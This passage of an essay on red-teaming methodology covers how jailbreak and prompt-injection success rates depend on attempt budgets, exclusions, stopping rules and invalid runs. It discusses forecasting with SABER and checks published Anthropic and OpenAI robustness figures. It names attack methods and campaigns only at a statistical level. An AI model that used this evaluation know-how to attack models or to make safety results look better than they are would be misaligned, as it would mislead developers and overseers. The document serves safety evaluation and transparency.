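Plotting these rates against the number of attempts shows whether the ranking depends on that number. A's curve stays below B's up to ten attempts. If two curves cross, as those for TAP and Best-of-N do, anyone claiming that one attack is stronger has to specify the number of attempts allowed.

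The curves also need margins of error. He and colleagues estimated theirs by drawing 2,000 random samples from their list of requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every curve each time. The curves kept their general shapes, but the margins for some attacks overlapped. This method measures how much the results depend on the choice of requests, but not how much they vary when the attacks are run again or when judges disagree.

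#### One exclusion list for every system

Using one exclusion list for both agents ensures that both rates cover the same cases. This works well if cases 9 and 10 had a defect that affected both agents, such as a missing file. But if B's team dropped them because the attacks had succeeded, dropping them for A too does not remove the bias, because the remaining cases were still chosen to make B look good. The reader would need B's results on those two cases. Unequal numbers of invalid runs can also distort the comparison, so the reader should calculate worst-case and best-case bounds for each agent.

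#### What a cut cannot fix

Cutting a long run at ten attempts can give a different result from running the attack with a limit of ten, because an attack may use its early attempts to gather information for later ones. In He and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN-Turbo began with four rounds of practice and Rainbow Teaming first built up a collection of prompts. Someone with only five calls would probably shorten these preparations, so the curves may understate what these attacks could do within five.

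Logs also cannot be used to calculate a rate over more attempts than were made. Huang and colleagues generated only one response per request with GCG, so a rate within 392 attempts would require new runs.

Testers who make the same number of attempts may still combine the results differently. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates succeeds. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer uses the same label for the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%. Readers can calculate both rates from a log that records the result of every template on every request.

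### Forecasting the rate for more attempts

When one campaign made 100 attempts per case and another made 1,000, the safest comparison is at 100. Comparing them at 1,000 requires forecasting the missing part of the shorter campaign's curve. SABER, the method proposed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, does this by assuming, as Kazdan and colleagues do, that the cases' chances of success follow a beta distribution. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that each case's chance stays the same across attempts.

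Under these assumptions, the share of unbroken cases falls roughly in proportion to a power of the number of attempts. If $R_n$ is the observed rate within $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from fitting the beta distribution to the number of successes on each case. It is small when many cases have a chance close to zero. Suppose 75% of cases broke within 100 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.4$, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share from 25% to 10%, so the forecast within 1,000 is 90%. With $\alpha = 0.16$, the forecast is only 83%. (One passage in the paper describes the effect of a small $\alpha$ the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

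Differences in the exponent $\alpha$ also explain why rankings can reverse. ADV-LLM, an attack that adds a generated string to each request, did better than random text changes on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the text changes. But $\alpha$ was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the text changes, which had the higher success rate by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, the rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for the text changes.

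The paper tests SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 159 requests. With 100 attempts per request, its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12 points. Like the first forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, it assumes that requests that haven't broken yet never will. But a request with a 1 in 500 chance of breaking on each attempt has an 82% chance of surviving 100 attempts and an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000.

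Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by 6 points, so such forecasts are not reliable upper limits. SABER can also estimate how many attempts it would take to break a chosen share of cases. In three examples with a target of 95%, it estimated 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223. A public Python package, also called *SABER*, implements the method.

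#### When the spread of difficulty has a different shape

The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with a success rate near 0% or 100%. Requests that never break are a particular problem because SABER's curve always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the 25% of cases that survived 100 attempts in the earlier example could never break, the rate within 1,000 attempts would still be 75%, not the forecast 90%.

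The shape of the curve also depends on the attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that without an injected prompt, success grows slowly, as a power of the number of samples, but with one it can grow exponentially. A tester should therefore not reuse a curve fitted to one attack for another. If every case has a 2% chance of breaking on each attempt, 13% of cases survive 100 attempts and fewer than 2% survive 200. Extrapolating from the 100-attempt result with $\alpha = 0.4$, taken from a different attack, would predict that 10% survive 200.

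Testers can check a forecast by continuing with a random sample of the unbroken cases up to the larger number of attempts.

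## What a report must disclose, with a published table checked

Most of the checks and corrections above need only a few counts, which testers already have when they calculate their own rates. The table lists those counts and the rules used to produce them. A report should also state the system's version and which safeguards were active.

| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
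| Planned cases | How many cases the testers planned, and how they chose them | The rate applies only to cases of that kind |
| Exclusions | How many cases they dropped for each reason, when, and whether they had seen results | Exclusions chosen after the results can move the rate in either direction |
| Attempt cap | The most attempts allowed on a case, and what counts as one attempt | More attempts break more cases |
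| Stopping rule for a case | Whether attempts continued after a success, and how many unbroken cases ended before the cap | Stopping at the first success lowers the attempt-level rate, and an abandoned case might have broken later |
| Stopping rule for the campaign | The planned size or the condition for ending, and any earlier looks at the results | Stopping on a good result makes the system look safer |
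| Invalid runs | The number of each kind for each system, and how the testers counted them | A system with many missing results may only appear safer |
| Re-runs | Which runs the testers repeated, why, and which result they kept | Repeats can give the attacker extra attempts |
| Judge and review | Who or what judged the responses, the score that ended a case, and the error rates in a human check of flagged and unflagged responses | False alarms add up over many attempts, and a review of flagged responses alone misses the successes that the judge missed |
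| Successes and denominators | Broken cases out of all cases, and successful attempts out of all attempts | The two rates answer different questions, and readers can check one against the other |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each rate that allows for repeated attempts on the same case | Ten attempts on one case usually tell readers less than one attempt on each of ten |
| Departures from the plan | Every change, with its date and reason, and the result without it | Readers can judge whether the change favoured anyone |

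Developers already report some of this. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explained that it left Claude Fable 5 out of a political bias chart because it had changed the test software and had not re-run that model. It also explained that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were missing from the bug bounty because it had withdrawn them in response to a US export-control directive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated list of changes, one of which corrects health scores after a misconfigured test.

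A published figure can have an unclear denominator. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's 0.19% in the bug bounty as a share of "unique attacks" in the text and of "all valid chat attempts" under the chart, and does not define "valid". If a participant sent the same failing text 50 times, it would count as one unique attack but perhaps as 50 valid attempts.

### From planned cases to a result

The CONSORT rules (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) ask medical researchers for a diagram showing how many people they assessed, how many they excluded and why, how many received each treatment, how many dropped out and how many remained in the analysis. Testers can do the same with test cases, as in this invented campaign.

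| Stage | Cases | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | |
| Excluded before the attacks | 20 | Agent failed the task without an attack (12), faulty environment (8) |
| Attacked | 180 | |
| No valid attempt | 9 | Server crashed (6), attacking model refused (3) |
| At least one valid attempt | 171 | |
| Broken | 36 | |
| Unbroken at the attempt cap | 135 | |

Attacks succeeded in 36 cases, but the testers could report four different rates.

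| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| 36 of the 171 cases with a valid attempt | 21.1% |
| 36 of the 180 cases attacked | 20% |
| 36 of the 200 cases planned | 18% |
| 45 of the 180 cases attacked, counting the 9 lost cases as broken | 25% |

Reporting 21.1% in effect treats the nine lost cases as if they would have broken as often as the others. For all 180 attacked cases, the rate would be 20% if none of the nine had broken and 25% if all of them had. The 18% figure comes from counting both the nine lost cases and the 20 excluded ones as successful defences. That is hard to justify for the eight excluded cases with a faulty environment, because nobody found out what the agent would do in them. A sensible report would use 21.1% as the main figure and add the range from 20% to 25%.

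The date of the exclusions also matters. If the testers had dropped the 20 cases after seeing the results, a suspicious reader could count them as broken too, which would give 65 out of 200, or 32.5%.

A table comparing several systems needs a column for each. The exclusions should be the same for all systems, but crashes and refusals usually differ. If testers abandoned any cases before the cap, those cases need their own row, because "unbroken" would otherwise cover both a case that survived 100 attempts and one that survived three.

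### What a reanalysis needs

Readers can check a rate with the minimum disclosures, but to recalculate it under another rule they usually need a log with one row per attempt. Each row should identify the system, the case, the attempt number and the attacker's session, since an attacker may learn within a session. It should also record the judge's score and verdict, any human verdict, the type of error if the run was invalid, and any earlier run that this one replaced. A code for the attack text lets readers spot repeats without seeing the text. The last row for each case should record why the attempts ended.

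With such a log, readers can cut two campaigns off at the same number of attempts, correct for abandoned cases, or check whether errors were more common in some kinds of cases.

Testers who don't want to publish a log can publish a summary of it instead. If they made ten attempts on every case, they can report how many cases had no successes, how many had one, and so on up to ten. These eleven counts are enough to estimate the success rate within any number of attempts up to ten, as long as the attacker didn't learn between attempts. They are also enough to calculate a margin of error that allows for differences between cases.

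### Checking the browser table for Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's browser tests, discussed earlier, had ten attempts on each of 129 environments (its term for the test cases here). Anthropic published the attempt-level rate and the number of broken environments for each model. The table shows its results without added safeguards and two figures calculated from them: the number of successful attempts out of 1,290, and the highest attempt-level rate possible if testers had stopped at the first success in each environment.

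| Model | Attempt-level rate | Broken environments | Successful attempts | Highest rate with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 | 383 | 10.9% |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 | 406 | 14.4% |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 | 229 or 230 | 8.0% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 | 12 | 0.74% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.01% | 7 | 13 | 0.57% |
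| Sonnet 4.6, with thinking | 50.7% | 98 | 654 | 24.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, without thinking | 47.3% | 99 | 610 | 24.8% |

Anthropic does not say whether attempts continued after a success, but its figures answer the question. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, attacks broke 81 environments and failed in the other 48. If testers had stopped at the first success, the unbroken environments would still have taken ten attempts each, and the broken ones at least one each. With $b$ broken cases out of $m$ and an attempt cap of $k$, the attempt-level rate could not exceed

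$$\frac{b}{b+(m-b)k} = \frac{81}{81+48\times 10} = \frac{81}{561} = 14.4\%.$$

The published rate of 31.5% is more than twice that, so the testers must have continued after a success. The same is true of every row in the table. The attempt-level rates are therefore not biased by early stopping, and readers can use them to estimate the average chance of success per attempt in these environments.

#### Missing runs

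The percentages also give some evidence about invalid runs. One more success in 1,290 attempts raises the rate by 0.078 percentage points, so a percentage rounded to two decimals would match a whole number of successes by chance only about one time in eight. Including the results with safeguards, Anthropic published five different nonzero rates (0.08%, 0.39%, 0.93%, 1.01% and 1.16%), and all five match, so it probably divided by all 1,290 planned attempts each time.

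If so, Anthropic did not drop crashed runs from the denominator. The card doesn't disclose whether any runs crashed or, if they did, whether the testers repeated them or counted them as failed attacks.

#### Margins of error

Anthropic notes that it ranked the results without accounting for the margin of error, and the table has no confidence intervals. Treating the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 with thinking as independent would give a 95% margin of 2.5 percentage points either side of 31.5%. That is too narrow, because some environments were clearly easier to break than others. If every attempt had the same 31.5% chance of success, about 98% of environments would have been broken within ten attempts, but only 63% were.

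The published counts put limits on the correct margin. The 406 successes fell in 81 environments, an average of five each. If nearly all of those environments had exactly five successes, the margin would be 4.2 points. If the successes were spread as unevenly as possible, with ten in each of 36 environments, two in another and one in each of the remaining 44, it would be 7.4 points. The correct margin is between these two values, up to three times the simple figure. It covers only the uncertainty from the choice of environments, as if Anthropic had drawn them at random from a larger collection.

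The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other tests. If another developer had made only five attempts on each environment, the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 would be its estimated success rate within five attempts, which could be anywhere from 46% to 63% depending on how the 406 successes were spread across the environments. This again assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. The eleven numbers described above would replace both ranges with single figures.

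#### How Anthropic chose the environments

Anthropic describes the environments as curated, never seen in training, and "selected to ensure attacks are always viewed". The rates therefore apply only to attacks the agent has viewed.

The description omits how many candidate environments there were, why Anthropic rejected the others, and which model had to view the attack during selection. If that was an older model, a newer one that reads pages differently might not view some of the attacks, which would lower its rate.

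A bigger gap is that Anthropic does not say which models the professional red-teamers were attacking when they wrote the attacks used in the browser table. In the same card, Anthropic warns that its coding results for Sonnet 4.6 are not directly comparable, because the attack software had trained against that model. The browser table has no such warning. If the red-teamers developed their attacks against Sonnet 4.6, part of the fall from 50.7% to 0.93% reflects attacks that fitted the older model better. That is unlikely to explain most of the fall, since attacks also succeeded in about 30% of attempts on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

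It is also unclear what the ten attempts were. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, which suggests that the attackers adjusted their text to each model's responses. But it says that the environments contain attacks, which suggests a fixed set. If the attackers adapted, each model faced different attacks. If the set was fixed, the models all faced the same ones, but a low rate would be weaker evidence that a model could resist someone who studied it.

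#### When safeguards seem to make things worse

Publishing both rates can also reveal results that need explaining. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, added safeguards cut the attempt-level rate for Sonnet 4.6 with thinking from 12.0% to 6.2%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from six to nine. In the coding tests, attacks broke 8 of 40 scenarios for Mythos 5 without safeguards and 11 with them.

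Safeguards should not make a scenario easier to break. Chance is a likely explanation for the reversal, because a scenario with a very small chance of success per attempt may break in one set of 200 attempts and survive the next. The attack software may also have searched differently when the safeguards blocked its usual approach. Anthropic does not comment on the reversal. Readers could tell from a log whether the extra scenarios each broke on a single attempt or many times. A report needs both figures, because the number of broken scenarios alone would have made these safeguards look harmful and the attempt-level rate alone would have hidden the extra broken scenarios.

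### The same questions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published several robustness figures when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its short summary for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026), calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no numbers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post omits the number of requests and how many times the testers sent each one. With 200 independent requests, the margin of error on Astra's figure would be about 4 percentage points, and with 2,000 it would be about 1. The 32.5-point gap between the models is much larger than either margin. The remaining 8.5% may overstate the attack success rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless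 answer.

#### Jailbreaks in the system card

The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and gives 95% intervals for the results. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts after being told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why the older models have lower refusal rates. The comparison therefore exaggerates Astra's improvement, for the same reason that Anthropic warns about Sonnet 4.6.

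Astra had been trained to resist attacks from some of the same attackers, which could also favour it in these tests. OpenAI dealt with this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data. The results for that half are the relevant ones for judging how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

For longer conversations, OpenAI plots results against the number of attempts. Astra counts as successful at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the plotted figure is 100% minus the rate within $n$. This plot is useful because readers can choose the budget that suits their situation. OpenAI calls the figure a "worst-case" rate, which is unrelated to the worst-case bound for missing results.

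#### Prompt injection

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI averages these figures "per defender query". If a query is one call to the model and an agent makes 20 calls in each test case, attacks could succeed in as many as 4.2% of cases. If the successes all came in the same few cases, the share could be as low as 0.21%. Reporting the number of cases with at least one successful attack would show the actual share.

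OpenAI also stopped reporting two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", explaining that recent models had reached the top of the scale on both.

The Gray Swan figure looks easiest to compare with other companies' results. On 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (This 8.5% is unrelated to the 8.5% of cyber requests that Astra didn't refuse.) In Anthropic's results on a different Gray Swan benchmark, described earlier, the rates were 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

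Readers can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored differently in the two companies' tests. OpenAI's benchmark included attacks from a further round in April. The companies may also have tested Sol with different settings or safeguards.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both reports, so readers can use it as a common reference. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 at a tenth of Sol's rate and against Astra at just under a third. This suggests Opus 5 is harder to attack than Astra on tasks of this kind, but the additional attacks may have suited some models more than others. Running both models on the same 1,810 attacks would give a clearer answer.

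OpenAI says it tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them too. If Sol did not, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% reflects both a better model and the added safeguards. The card also doesn't explain how Gray Swan chose the 1,810 attacks or which models those attacks had originally succeeded against. Neither company says how many runs were invalid or repeated in its account of these tests.

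### What official guidance asks for

The closest US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks for automated evaluations of language models, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft in January 2026, invited comments until 31 March and described adoption as voluntary. International guidance from July 2026 still linked to that draft.

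Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft asks evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. This documentation would help in adversarial testing, where people often calculate a rate from the log of a search for flaws. But according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks that stay the same over time, and they are less suitable when people take part or conditions change. Running a fixed set of stored attacks is fairly close to a structured, stable task, unlike a campaign in which human attackers adapt.

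NIST has also published a document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. It separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, because the two need different calculations (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The margin of error for an attack rate depends on the same choice. Variation between Anthropic's 129 environments adds uncertainty only if readers want to know about other web pages.

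The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its next draft, announced in November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, covers how much AI systems help people do things they otherwise couldn't, rather than attack rates.

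The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, even when automated, and the interpretation of results, but some of its advice still applies to attack campaigns. For example, it recommends comparing automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample, which would include responses that the automated judge had not flagged. It also recommends that evaluators who revise their prompts between runs record what they changed, why, and how this affected the results.

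Only the European Union's rules include a legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the act. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

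According to the network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, which is hard to show without counting invalid runs and exclusions. External validity means that the result carries over to real use, so it depends on how the testers chose their cases. Another team would need to know the attempt cap and the stopping rules to reproduce the test. A developer could therefore need most of the checklist to meet the code's requirements. But a developer can document a test without publishing the documentation, so anyone outside the company and the regulator may never see it.

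### Objections to disclosure

These disclosures add work for developers. Reporting the counts adds little, because testers already need them to calculate a rate. Even a full log would be small. Anthropic's browser table covers seven model settings, each with and without safeguards, so a log of every attempt would have 18,060 rows, which fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. The tasks that need people take the most work, especially reading a sample of unflagged responses to find missed successes. A small team could limit that sample to a few dozen cases and report the wide margin of error that results.

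Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold information. If a developer publishes its test cases, other developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test loses its value. But disclosing the number of cases doesn't create this risk. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, kept the questions in its DualChem chemistry benchmark private. It still disclosed that there were 600 questions, that experts had reviewed them, and that it had tested about 30 models.

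When the records are confidential, someone with access can check the report against them. Anthropic did a version of this for the section of the Sonnet 5 card on the model's own behaviour. It gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft was fair. In a review that Anthropic published, the model reported no material misrepresentation but identified two internal concerns that the draft did not fully reflect. This is useful, but a company's own model is not an independent auditor, and the review did not cover the prompt-injection tests. A government institute or an outside firm could check the exclusions and invalid runs in an attack campaign in the same way.

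Counts and rules give attackers very little help, although the possibility of helping them is the most serious objection to disclosure. An attacker still wouldn't know which attacks worked after learning that 81 of 129 environments broke, that each had ten attempts and that testers continued after a success. The attack rate, which developers already publish, is probably more useful to an attacker choosing a target.

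More detailed records can do harm. If a log labels a case "send a payment" and records that the attack worked every time, attackers can learn where to start, even if the attack's text is withheld. They might also learn which requests a provider's filter blocks from the number of each kind of invalid run. Testers can replace case names with codes, combine small categories, and withhold details until the developer has fixed the flaw. In some tests, such as those of help with biological weapons, some information may be too dangerous to release at all. Even then, the table that tracks planned cases through to results would rarely add to the danger.

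Developers may also worry that disclosure will make them look bad. A company that reports 21.1%, with a range from 20% to 25%, can appear less secure than a competitor that reports 18% from the same results without explaining its denominator. This puts the first company to disclose at a disadvantage. Organisations that run tests for several developers, as Gray Swan does, are well placed to remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone to use the same format. Large customers could do the same.

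### Publishing the plan in advance

The item on departures from the plan is useful only if readers can be sure what the plan was. Medical researchers register their trials before recruiting patients, so anyone can later compare the report with the plan. Testers could likewise publish their plan before testing begins, including the number of cases and how they will choose them, the exclusion rules, the attempt cap, both stopping rules, the treatment of invalid runs, and the rate they will use as the main result.

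A public register would also show which campaigns never produced a report. Suppose the true share of cases that break is 10% and a developer commissions three campaigns of 100 cases each. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, the reported rate will be about 7.5% on average, even though each campaign was sound. Readers could not detect this selection from the published report, however detailed it was.

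But a developer who reads the plan can prepare for the test. If the plan specifies email agents and ten attempts per case, the developer could train the model for those conditions. Testers can avoid this by giving the plan to a third party or by publishing only a hash of it, the kind of short code that competition organisers use to find duplicate attacks. When the testers release the plan with the results, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

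A hash does not show that there was only one plan. Testers could write a plan for every combination of optional exclusions, publish a hash of each, and later release only the one that gave the best result. The third party therefore needs to keep a public list of every plan each team has filed, with dates, even while the contents remain sealed.

A search for new flaws can't follow a detailed plan, because skilled attackers pursue whatever looks promising. The testers can still set the budget, the condition for ending the search and what will count as a finding in advance. If they also want a rate, they can plan a separate set of attempts for it and leave the search attempts out of the denominator.

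Plans should also allow for changes, since testers may find halfway through that a case is broken. With the plan on file, readers can see what the testers changed, when and why.
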